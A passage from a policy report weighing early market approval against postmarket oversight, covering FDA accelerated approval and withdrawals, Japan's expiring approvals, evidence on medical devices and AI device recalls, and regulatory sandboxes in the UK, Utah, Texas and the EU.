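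The last major change is to the procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA must give the company notice and an explanation, and offer it a meeting and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has already considered the matter. These steps replace the kind of formal hearing that took two years to arrange for Makena. However, the law sets no time limit on these steps, and the FDA is still not required to withdraw approval.

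### Pepaxto: the first test of the new procedure

The FDA first used this procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It had approved the drug on 26 February 2021 based on response rates among 97 patients in a single-arm trial. Ten weeks later, the maker, Oncopeptides, submitted the first results of its confirmatory trial of 495 patients. Pepaxto had not delayed the growth of the cancer, and patients taking it lived about five months less than those on the comparison treatment. The difference in survival was worrying, though it could have been due to chance.

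According to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024), Oncopeptides reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group, departing from the agreed analysis plan, and concluded that the trial had succeeded after all. In October 2021 the company asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, but it rescinded that request in January 2022. Advisers voted 14 to 2 against the drug in September 2022. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it on 23 February 2024.

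The new procedure took 231 days, compared with 30 months for Makena and 11 months for Avastin, a cancer drug that lost its breast cancer approval in 2011. Tobolowsky and Butler say in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (2024) that the procedure probably went faster because an advisory committee had already met.

But the approval stayed in force for more than 33 months after the first bad results, and 26 of those months had passed before the procedure began. The delay did less harm than it could have because Oncopeptides had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021. A company with a profitable drug would have had more reason to keep selling it.

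Peter Marks, the senior FDA official who decided the appeal, rejected keeping Pepaxto on sale for a smaller group of patients during further studies. Four months later he overruled his own staff to widen the approval of Elevidys, whose confirmatory trial had also missed its main goal. The cases differed, since Pepaxto's trial suggested shorter survival and boys with Duchenne, which Elevidys treats, had few other treatments. Still, a company with a failed trial can reasonably hope that the FDA will use its discretion in the company's favour.

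### How the FDA has used its powers since

Most companies withdraw a failed drug without a formal dispute, so the new procedure may matter mainly as a threat. The software vendor IntuitionLabs, drawing on FDA records, lists two cancer drugs that lost approved uses in 2026. Xpovio did so in April, and Tazverik lost two uses in June after its confirmatory trial raised a safety concern.

The FDA seems to have been firmer before approval. According to Pink Sheet, Richard Pazdur, then the agency's head of cancer drugs, said no one should be surprised when it rejects drugs whose confirmatory trials are not far enough along. He cited the difficult withdrawal of Pepaxto.

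There is little evidence that confirmatory trials now start earlier. Pink Sheet counted 11 new drugs and biological products with accelerated approval in 2023, and all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory trial under way or finished. But FDORA became law in the last days of 2022, so companies must have planned many of these trials before it passed. The FDA had also pressed some companies to start trials early before it could require them to. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare similar drugs approved before and after it.

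### Japan's approvals that expire

Japan has a different system for regenerative products, which include cell and gene therapies. Under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024), a product can enter the market once trials confirm its safety and suggest that it will work. The approval lasts at most seven years and expires if the maker does not confirm the benefit.

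HeartSheet was the first product to reach the end of this process. Doctors took muscle cells from a patient's thigh, grew them into sheets and placed the sheets on the failing heart. Japan approved it for five years in September 2015, after a trial of seven patients. Recruitment for the follow-up study was slow, so in 2019 the government extended the approval to eight years.

The study compared 49 patients who received HeartSheet with 102 who did not. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate of death from heart disease was 1.9 times as high with HeartSheet, although the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.8 and 4.4 (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024)). Patients' symptoms did seem to improve. Six months after treatment, about 29% still had severe symptoms, compared with 73% of the other group, so HeartSheet might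 have passed if the study had relied on symptoms rather than deaths. But patients and doctors knew who had received the sheets, which can bias how they judge symptoms.

In July 2024 the government refused HeartSheet full approval. It only had to find that the maker had not shown a benefit, not prove that the product was harmful or useless.

Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, left the market in the same year. Its maker, AnGes, had first sought ordinary approval in 2008 but withdrew the application because regulators could not reach a conclusion from its data. It applied again ten years later with an additional small study and received a five-year conditional approval in March 2019. The follow-up study did not reproduce the earlier results. In June 2024, AnGes told investors it was withdrawing its application for full approval, so the conditional approval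 would lapse, sales would end and it would recall remaining stock. The case shows that an easier approval route can attract products that have already run into difficulty on the standard one.

The system has also had a success with Stemirac, a cell therapy for spinal cord injuries. The therapy received conditional approval in late 2018, and its maker applied for full approval in November 2025, shortly before the seven-year limit. Pharma Japan reported that it received full approval a year later.

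### Whether automatic expiry works better

In the table, the last column counts the months from early approval to removal, or to full approval where the product succeeded.

| Product | Early approval | Later result | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena | February 2011 | No benefit, 2019 | FDA withdrew it, April 2023 | 146 |
| HeartSheet | September 2015 | No benefit shown | Japan refused full approval, July 2024 | 106 |
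| Collategene | March 2019 | Earlier result not reproduced | Approval lapsed, June 2024 | 63 |
| Oxbryta | November 2019 | More deaths than on placebo | Maker withdrew it, September 2024 | 58 |
| Aduhelm | June 2021 | Trial abandoned | Maker gave it up, November 2024 | 41 |
| Pepaxto | February 2021 | No benefit, possible harm, May 2021 | FDA withdrew it, February 2024 | 36 |
| Elevidys, patients who cannot walk | June 2024 | Two deaths, 2025 | FDA removed this use, November 2025 | 17 |
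| Leqembi | January 2023 | Slightly slower decline | Full approval, July 2023 | 6 |
| Stemirac | Late 2018 | Sufficient for full approval | Full approval, November 2026 | about 95 |

Japan's two removals were no faster than the American ones. A product whose early approval is due to expire can stay on sale while regulators consider an application for full approval. HeartSheet's maker applied just before its eight years ran out and kept the approval for another ten months.

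Expiry makes delay costly for the company instead of profitable, so it would have helped most with a maker that let its trial drift.

A seven-year limit on approval would have done little about Pepaxto, because the unfavorable results arrived ten weeks after approval and the limit would not have taken effect until 2028. A long deadline helps when a company fails to produce evidence, but a regulator also needs a way to respond to unfavorable results before the deadline.

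A deadline can also pass before the evidence is available. A seven-year limit on Makena would have run out in February 2018, about a year before the trial results. The FDA would then have had to grant an extension or remove a drug that was widely believed to be effective and was the only one approved for its purpose. Japan granted an extension for HeartSheet. Australia leaves less room for extensions. Its provisional registration lasts two years at first and six at most, and changing the trial plan does not give a company more time (TGA's *Applying for provisional registration extension or transition to full registration*).

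Japan's rule also hasn't faced a hard political test, because few patients or investors had much to lose when HeartSheet and Collategene left the market. The HeartSheet follow-up study was meant to include everyone who received the treatment, and only 67 such patients had enrolled. Collategene's sales in its last full year were 23 million yen, or roughly $160,000. A government might find it much harder to let the approval of a widely used drug expire.

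A time limit may also make regulators more willing to grant initial approval on weak evidence. In March 2026 Japan conditionally approved two treatments made from reprogrammed human cells, ReHeart for heart disease and Amchepry for Parkinson's disease. The surgeon Hiroshi Kawaguchi pointed out that the studies behind them had only seven or eight patients and no randomised control groups, according to Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use*. The makers aim to treat 75 patients with ReHeart and 35 with Amchepry over the next seven years (The Nation's *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products*). Unless the benefits are large, groups of that size could produce results as uncertain as HeartSheet's.

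Public insurance will pay for both treatments in the meantime. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) warns that the scheme risks endorsing costly treatments of unclear value. Japan set new pricing rules for conditionally approved products in January 2026, after officials backed halving the profit allowance in their prices. Lower prices before confirmation would give companies a reason to finish their studies early instead of using the full seven years.

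A regulator could combine an expiry date with a shorter deadline that starts when a confirmatory trial fails. Suppose the FDA had been required to propose withdrawing Pepaxto within 90 days of receiving the bad results, unless Oncopeptides could show why the drug should stay. Even if the rest of the procedure had taken the same 231 days, the approval would have ended in March 2022, almost two years earlier than it did. An advisory committee meeting would have added some time, and a rule this strict would sometimes remove a useful drug because of a badly designed trial. But the company, which knows most about the trial, would have a strong reason to explain quickly what went wrong.

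## Medical devices: relaxed review and the record of postmarket surveillance

Studies of accelerated approval could not compare early access with full review of the same drugs. Medical devices come closer to allowing that comparison, because for years Europe required less evidence than the United States before a new device went on sale, and the FDA has several times moved whole types of device into a class with lighter review.

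### Stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) tracked the stents used each month from 2004 to 2013 at 416 hospitals in five European countries and 372 in the United States.

Makers had to show in both markets that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it worked, usually from a large randomised trial, whereas the private certifiers who approve devices in Europe accepted smaller and cheaper studies. Among stents with published trials, the median number of patients tested before launch was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe. Only a fifth of the stents entering Europe had a published trial. But European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and stents sold in both markets reached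 Europe ten months earlier.

European makers could enter the market early, as on a fast track, but did not have to provide extra evidence or accept added oversight in return. Europe is therefore a good place to see how much doctors learn about a product from use alone.

Grennan and Town inferred this from doctors' choices. When doctors know little about a new stent, they may use it far more or far less than they will once they know how good it is. As they learn, its use settles near a long-run level. For each month after launch, Grennan and Town measured how far a stent's use typically was from that level.

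Some of the stents on sale in Europe were also in large US trials, and interim results came out at conferences and in journals. At launch, doctors' use of these stents was about as unsettled as their use of the others. Over two years, the measure of how unsettled use was fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for stents in US trials, and doctors used them more. For the others it fell from 0.99 to 0.84, which could be chance. Doctors' use of artery-widening balloons, which faced similar rules in Europe and the United States, showed no sign of learning either.

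The CoStar stent had looked promising in small early studies, and doctors in Europe were implanting it. A large US trial then found that it worked less well than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed. The doctors using it had apparently not noticed the problem.

In this simple comparison, the gap between the two groups is too small to rule out chance. The difference is clearer in Grennan and Town's full model, which also accounts for prices, competing products and differences between hospitals. It estimates that doctors learn a substantial amount from trials and nothing from ordinary use, although within the margin of error they could learn about a quarter as much from use as from trials. The likely reason is that nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient fared afterwards.

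### How long to test, and what monitoring could be worth

A longer trial makes doctors surer of a stent, but it delays the stent and costs its maker roughly $1.6 million a month, which may keep some products off the market. Grennan and Town weigh these effects and find that the best trial would last 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required and would raise the combined benefit to patients and firms by about 4–6%. US policy was already close to this. On average, stents reached the United States ten months after Europe, and the newer drug-coated ones arrived 17 months after.

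Europe had less reason to demand longer trials because its doctors could learn from the American ones. Once the model includes this, the best extension falls to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain falls to 1–3%. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europe would have lost 6.4% of the benefit it got from stents. A country's fast track can therefore look better than it is when another country's full review supplies the evidence.

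The study also models a case in which doctors learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost. Longer trials before launch would then be unnecessary, and the total benefit would be 15–18% higher than under the best policy that relies on premarket trials alone. The top of that range is worth about $576 million a year for the United States.

This is probably the best numerical case for trading review for monitoring, but it describes an ideal. Real monitoring costs money, and doctors don't assign stents at random, so a stent they reserve for their sickest patients will look worse than it is. Monitoring could, though, pick up rare injuries that trials miss. If doctors learn less from monitoring than they would from a trial, some of the longer premarket testing is still worthwhile.

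Both markets tested for safety, so the study cannot show what would happen if a regulator dropped safety tests. Grennan and Town mention an FDA review of 12 devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not. Four had caused significant harm, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. But the agency compiled these 12 cases to answer its critics, so they cannot show how common such failures are. The study also measures benefit by what doctors chose rather than by patients' health, although in trials, patients who received the stents that doctors preferred tended to need fewer repeat procedures.

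### Devices that moved to a lighter class

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Most Class III devices need full premarket approval, most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, and makers of most Class I devices only have to register. In one survey, mainly of young companies, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

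*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that the FDA moved down a class with similar types that it left alone or moved later.

| Move | Device types | Innovation | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | 12, including soft contact lenses and digital mammography machines | Patents and new devices up by 140% or more | No clear change |
| Class II to I, mainly in 1996 and 1998 | Lower-risk products such as ventilator tubing | Patents up 62%, but statistically uncertain | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |
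| Class II to I, 2015 | More than 200 | New firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years | No clear change |

In every comparison Rogers tried, moving devices from Class III to Class II led to a large increase in innovation, especially among firms with little FDA experience. The least experienced quarter of firms submitted about 850% more new devices, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced quarter. Some of the percentage increases are from a low base. For example, the number of new firms entering rose by 600%, from 0.1 to about 0.7 a year for each device type.

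The safety results for this group are less reassuring than "no clear change" suggests. Rogers's preferred estimate is a sizeable rise in hospitalisations, though it could be due to chance. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), which describes an earlier draft, reported that hospitalisations had increased while deaths and life-threatening events had not. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides on another early version, the economist Matthew Fiedler described the adverse-event results as mixed and somewhat noisy. With only 12 device types, the study could easily miss a moderate increase in harm.

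Devices that moved from Class II to Class I seem to have become safer. Hospitalisations fell, patents were about twice as likely to mention safety, and recalls eventually dropped to about half the number for comparable devices. Prices for procedures using the devices fell by 32%, probably because of new competition.

### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers attributes the safety gains to greater legal liability. In the early 1990s, a company sued over a Class II device could often defeat the claim by pointing to the device's FDA clearance. Manufacturers lost that defence when the FDA moved their devices down to Class I, where devices have no clearance. They could then expect to pay more for injuries, which gave them a reason to design safer products.

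Two findings support this. Large firms improved safety more than small ones, as Shavell's analysis of firms that cannot pay their damages would predict. And safety did not measurably change after the 2015 round, when most makers no longer had a legal defence to lose.

The timing makes the explanation less certain. In 1996, the Supreme Court's decision in Medtronic v. Lohr weakened the same defence for Class II devices in general. Makers whose devices moved to Class I in 1998 therefore had less protection left to lose, and makers whose devices stayed in Class II had also lost some of theirs. At least part of the new pressure came from the court rather than the FDA.

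The measure of harm changed at around the same time, because the FDA's database of device incidents, MAUDE, began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996. Rogers acknowledges that this probably exaggerates the immediate drop in injuries. But reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, as did the number of serious events per procedure for the 15 device types where Rogers could calculate it. The improvement therefore seems real, though its cause is harder to establish.

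The study tests whether the threat of lawsuits can partly replace premarket review. It probably can for simple, familiar products made by companies with money to lose. The study does not test a fast track directly, because these firms did not accept closer monitoring in exchange for lighter review.

### Why software may be different

Rogers's results depended heavily on the age of the technology. When a device type moved from Class III to Class II, serious events tended to become a larger share of its incident reports if the type was less than about 30 years old, and a smaller share if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the turning point was about 63 years. Both figures are rough because they come from lines fitted to scattered results. But the pattern makes sense, because engineers need time to learn how a product fails before anyone can write good standards for it. Most AI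 software for reading scans is much younger than 30 years.

Lawsuits are also likely to work less well for such software. A patient whose spinal implant breaks can usually find out what happened, but one whose tumour the software missed may never learn that software was involved. The doctor who signed the report is also a more obvious person to sue than the software's maker. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their products. Insurance would help when a company cannot pay damages, but not when nobody traces the injury to its product.

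If the FDA moved AI software to Class I today, the 2015 round would be a better guide than the 1990s rounds, because most Class II devices now have little legal protection to lose. Makers of devices for which the FDA has set specific requirements may still have some. The 2015 results suggest that more companies would enter and that safety would not improve. It is harder to say whether safety would stay the same, because the products the FDA chose in 2015 were ones it already considered low-risk.

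The stent results may not carry over to software, because evidence about software can go out of date with the next update, while what doctors learn about a stent this year will still be true next year.

Grennan and Town's results also depend on how much new products vary in quality. If new stents had varied half as much, almost no testing beyond the European level would have been worthwhile. If they had varied twice as much, the best extension would have been 18 or 19 months, with a gain of 10–13%. The results also depend on how fast trials produce information. With trials five times as informative in the model, the best extension fell to about 10 months, because a shorter trial was enough. Tests on stored scans can cover many cases quickly, but the London mammography study showed that they can miss problems that appear within two weeks of live use.

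Unlike stents, software can record every reading it makes. Hospitals could therefore learn much more from using it than doctors learned from stents, but only if someone checks the readings against what later happened to the patients.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled. A recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it. The study counted 182 recall events, but it treated each pairing of a recall with a device as one event, so a single fault could count several times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the events. The rest included delays, loss of function and physical hazards, which may have had nothing to do with the AI.

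About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. Another calculation in the study allows for this, and the risk is still highest early on. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and then about 1.5% a year over the next two.

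Recalls were also slow to finish. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. They counted tests on past patients' data as validation, as well as trials with new patients. If the link is causal, it is evidence against relaxing premarket review, since better testing could have caught the faults that surface early. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* supports the same conclusion, because it attributes half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software, and those faults existed before the devices were sold.

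A newer study makes the link look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, most of which were probably also in the earlier study. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of the devices with one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

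Much of the risk seems to come from hardware. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. However, Ren and colleagues also adjusted for user-reported problems with each device. If poor testing leads to problems and problems lead to recalls, that adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. The true effect may lie between the two studies' estimates.

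*PROACTIVE-AI* predicts at clearance which devices are likely to be recalled, and its most useful predictor was the number of patients in clinical trials. It used data collected by Lee and colleagues, so it is not independent support. Still, a regulator might use a tool like this to decide which new products to watch most closely.

In the study by Ren and colleagues, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. That is shorter than the 20.4 months the regulator had to remove bad products if the fast track was to break even in the earlier worked example. However, the median covers only devices whose faults somebody found, and a recall can stay open for years.

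*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had a recall and 5.2% had a reported adverse event, both lower than for other 510(k) devices. The lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer or that their faults are harder to see.

### What the incident reports leave out

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would probably cause serious harm if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) collected the reports on AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. It found 943 reports in total for the 823 devices it covered.

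Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most reports concerned two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. These are not necessarily the worst products, because their makers may report more carefully than others, or more people may use them. The database does not record how many people use each device.

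The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location and date of a fault matter more for AI than for most products, because without them nobody can tell whether faults cluster at one hospital or began after an update.

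The categories can mislead as well. Two of the 943 reports recorded deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death had nothing to do with the device, and in the other there was no sign that it did. About 91% of the reports were in the category "malfunction", which suits a cracked part or a frozen screen but, Babic and colleagues argue, not the typical problems of AI, such as software that performs worse for one ethnic group or that slowly gets worse as a hospital's patients change.

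Many of the recalls seem to have begun without a public incident report. Ren and colleagues searched the US database and safety notices from 18 European countries for each device, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 that were recalled. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports. But companies probably found many of these faults through their own checks or through complaints that never reached a public database. A regulator that depends on public reports would often learn of a fault only after the company had.

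### Why a wrong reading rarely counts as a fault

A glucose monitor that shows an impossible number is plainly broken, but software that misses a tumour may be working as promised, because no maker promises that its software will catch every tumour. Any fault lies in how many cancers it misses, which nobody can see from a single case.

Suppose a group of hospitals screens 10,000 women a year and about 80 of them have cancer, which is close to the rate in the London study. Software that catches 85% of cancers will miss 12. If an update or a new scanner lowers the detection rate to 70%, it will miss 24. The 12 additional misses look like the 12 expected ones. Different doctors will find them, often a year or more later, and some of the women will have moved to another hospital.

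A radiologist may catch some of these cancers when the software misses them. That protects the patient, but it can also hide the problem, because there is no injury to report. If the radiologist misses the cancer too, the hospital is likely to record a human error. Neither case requires anyone to tell the FDA that the software may be getting worse.

Babic and colleagues describe a January 2019 report about software that analyses blood flow to the heart. A hospital patient got a negative result and later had serious chest pain and another scan. The case was noticed only because the patient fell ill and came back. If the patient had gone to a different hospital, or if the symptoms had taken several years to appear, staff might never have connected them with the earlier result.

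To detect a change in accuracy, someone has to count all the readings, including those that seemed normal, and find out later which patients were ill. In the example, a rise from 12 misses to 24 would be clearly distinguishable from chance. But a small hospital that screens 1,000 women a year would see its misses rise from about one to about two, which it could not distinguish from chance. Many hospitals do not check their AI tools after installing them, and those that do would usually need to pool their results with other hospitals to learn anything about rare diseases.

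The FDA can order companies to study devices after they go on sale, but as Hilzenrath reported, many of these studies run late. Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive, similar to Japan's expiring approvals. A device's clearance would lapse unless its maker supplied confirmatory data. The rule would have to set how many hospitals must take part, because the small hospital in the example would need 25 years to find the roughly 200 cancers an accuracy study requires.

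## Regulatory sandboxes: funding, consumer harm and the new AI schemes

Regulatory sandboxes let a firm test its product under a permission that expires after a fixed period, similar to the expiry date that Lee and colleagues suggested for AI devices. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the first sandbox for financial technology firms, or fintechs, in 2016. More than 50 jurisdictions have since followed (Nabil, *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, 2025).

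### How a sandbox runs

A firm applies by describing its product, naming the rules that get in its way and proposing safeguards for customers. If the regulator admits the firm, they agree on how the rules will apply during the test, how many customers the firm may serve and what it must report. Most financial sandboxes limit testing to between six months and two years, according to the law professor Hilary Allen, whom Nabil cites.

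The firm reports to the regulator during the test. Under Utah's general sandbox law, which is separate from its legal and AI schemes, participants file quarterly reports that include consumer complaints. A firm that stops early must also report what it did to protect its customers (Utah Code (2026)). When the test ends, the firm has to follow the ordinary rules or stop selling, unless the regulator has changed the rules for everyone.

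Limits on the number of users and the length of a test keep harm small, but a small test, like a small drug trial, can miss faults that are rare or slow to appear. When a test finds no faults, the regulator therefore has good reason to let the firm serve more customers, but little reason to lift every limit at once.

### Waivers and advice

A sandbox trades review for oversight only if it relaxes a rule. The regulator may waive the rule, replace it with a tailored one, or promise not to punish a firm for breaking it. Other sandboxes only advise firms on rules that still apply in full. This advice can also get a product to market sooner, because the firm makes fewer mistakes in its application, and customers keep all the protection the rules provide.

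Nabil, of the US think tank National Taxpayers Union Foundation, supports sandboxes but warns that a waiver favours firms in the sandbox over similar firms that still have to obey the rule. He would limit tests to one or two years, waive a rule only if it seriously hinders the test, and apply the lessons to every firm in the market.

Few American firms have sought this advantage. At least ten US states created fintech sandboxes, but several had admitted no firms by late 2021. Arizona's had admitted 11 and Hawaii's 16, while the FCA's had admitted more than 100. States cannot waive federal rules, which cover much of finance, so their sandboxes may not have been worth the trouble for firms.

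### What the UK sandbox did for fintechs

The best study of a sandbox's effects, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), examined how much capital UK fintechs raised before and after they entered the FCA's sandbox. The data ran from the start of 2014 to mid-2019, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*.

Firms entered the sandbox at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each firm's funding with the change at similar firms outside it. Investors were putting more money into fintech generally, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the sandbox's effect.

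After entering a sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%, which would turn a 10% chance into 15%. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

The working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), looked at why. Smaller and younger firms gained most, and more of the money came from first-time investors and from investors outside the UK. These investors usually know least about a firm, so the regulator's decision to admit it probably reassured them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that part of the benefit came from the FCA's guidance, which a regulator could offer without relaxing any rules.

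But the FCA did not choose firms at random. A company may apply to a sandbox just when it is ready to launch and about to look for investors, and the study's design cannot fully rule out this timing. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after one start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and those already there raised more money. The sandbox may have helped whole industries, in which case the 15% figure understates its effect. But the FCA may also have picked firms from industries already growing fast.

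Even if the sandbox caused all of the extra funding, that would not show that it kept customers safe. Investors want a firm to grow and make a profit, and a lending app with hidden fees might do both. Survival doesn't show safety either, since a firm with more money lasts longer whether or not its product is good. Measuring safety would have required data on how many customers lost money or complained, for example, and how that compared with customers of firms outside the sandbox.

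### Admission as a badge of approval

The extra funding supports a common complaint that firms use sandbox admission as a badge of approval. Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money* reported that entry acts as a "stamp of approval" for investors. But a regulator admits a firm to find out whether its product works, so admission shows at most that officials found the idea promising and the safeguards acceptable.

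Professional investors can probably tell the difference, and they can ask to see the test results. Customers are more likely to assume the regulator has vouched for the product. The EPA's Performance Track label had the same weakness.

A regulator could reduce the confusion by announcing only the firms that complete their tests, along with the results. This would be less open, though, and customers of a firm under test should know that they are taking part in an experiment.

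### Utah's legal sandbox: counting complaints

Utah's sandbox for legal services provides a count of harm to customers, which the UK study lacks. Most US states let only lawyers give legal advice or own law firms. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court began letting other providers operate under supervision, hoping to make legal help cheaper. The court planned a two-year trial but in 2021 extended it to 2027.

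*Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reports 14 complaints across more than 76,000 services up to January 2024. Nine involved a harm that the scheme defines, or about 0.012% of services. IAALS gives the share as below 0.01%, which is slightly too low. Three audits of services also found no material or substantial harm and rated the work at least satisfactory.

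These figures are encouraging, but complaints probably miss a lot of bad legal work. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until its author dies, and an immigrant who is refused a visa may not know that a better application would have succeeded. If only one in ten harmed customers complained, the true rate of harm would be about one in 840 services. Some customers bought several services, so the rate per customer is higher.

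There is also no comparable figure for ordinary lawyers, so it is unclear whether one harm in 8,400 services is better or worse than their rate.

The services in the sandbox were also less innovative than its purpose suggests. By early 2024 it had authorised 51 providers, but none in the category for the most innovative services. Lawyers were involved in 79% of services, up from 72% at the start. The low complaint rate is therefore mostly evidence about modest changes to legal practice, and it provides little evidence of what would happen if software or people without legal training worked alone.

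*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) relied on the scheme's own monthly reports, interviews with six of its leaders and a survey of providers. Only 35 of the 90 organisations contacted replied, and just one of those had been refused entry. The evaluators also had a stake in the result, because Utah based its sandbox largely on a model that their organisation, IAALS, had published in 2019.

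The sandbox depended on volunteers and had too few staff, so the court has since begun charging fees and narrowed what the sandbox covers. The sandbox's public reports have also become less detailed. IAALS found that providers did not understand what data they had to supply, and that people worried customers would think the court endorsed the services.

IAALS estimates that the sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for every dollar spent in its first three years. That return is modest, and the estimate depends on how the evaluators assigned a dollar value to benefits such as easier access to legal help.

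### AI sandboxes in Utah and Texas

Utah also has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which a 2024 state law created. The office can sign an agreement that softens the penalties a company would face for breaking state rules during a test. The agreement may lower fines, give the company time to fix a problem before the state penalizes it, or set out when the company must compensate users. The 2024 law limited these agreements to 12 months, with one possible 12-month extension.

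The office has used this power for medical AI. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose software renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software may work alone on that class.

This is a small version of staged authorisation, and how much it can show depends on the number of reviews. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 in 1,000. Reviewing 250 renewals is enough to catch software that often goes wrong, but would probably miss a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals. Regular checks on a sample of later renewals would help, especially if they also covered what happened to the patients.

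Texas began a broader scheme on 1 January 2026, when its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect. Companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months, or longer with good cause, without some of the licences and permissions that state law normally requires. The state cannot prosecute or fine them for breaking a waived rule during that time. But it cannot waive the Act's own bans, which include one on AI designed to encourage self-harm. In return, companies report every quarter on how well the system works, how they are reducing its risks, and what consumers and others affected by it say.

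More states are setting up sandboxes for health AI while federal rules stall. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, thinks the main obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026). A sandbox could supply that proof, but only if companies have to measure patients' health as well as how often staff use the product.

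### The European Union: no fines for honest mistakes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to create or join at least one AI sandbox. These sandboxes mostly help companies comply with the Act. They also protect a company from fines for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed test plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The company still has to pay for any damage it causes, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

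A company loses less by staying out of this kind of sandbox than it would by staying out of one that let its rivals ignore a rule altogether. But a company that takes part can use the sandbox's records to show that it complies with the Act, which may help it reach the market sooner.

According to Kraus's *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026), the Act originally gave member states until August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed changes including an EU-wide sandbox from 2028 and more real-world testing, for example in the car industry.

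The same proposal would delay the rules for high-risk AI until technical standards or other support is ready. The delay makes sense for companies that cannot yet tell what the rules require. But it would also weaken companies' reasons to join a sandbox, which offers little relief from rules that don't apply yet.

The European Commission also wanted to drop the requirement for a standard post-market monitoring plan, to give companies more flexibility. If each company designs its own plan, regulators will find it harder to compare or combine results. The proposal would make monitoring less consistent, even though more testing on real people is a reason to make it more consistent.

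### The UK: a proposed waiver scheme and an advisory one

The UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Companies would test AI products while the government temporarily switched off or adjusted particular rules. Each company would need a licence, and officials could stop a test or impose a fine if the company broke the terms or created an unacceptable risk. The government asked for views on whether one central body or the existing regulators should run the lab.

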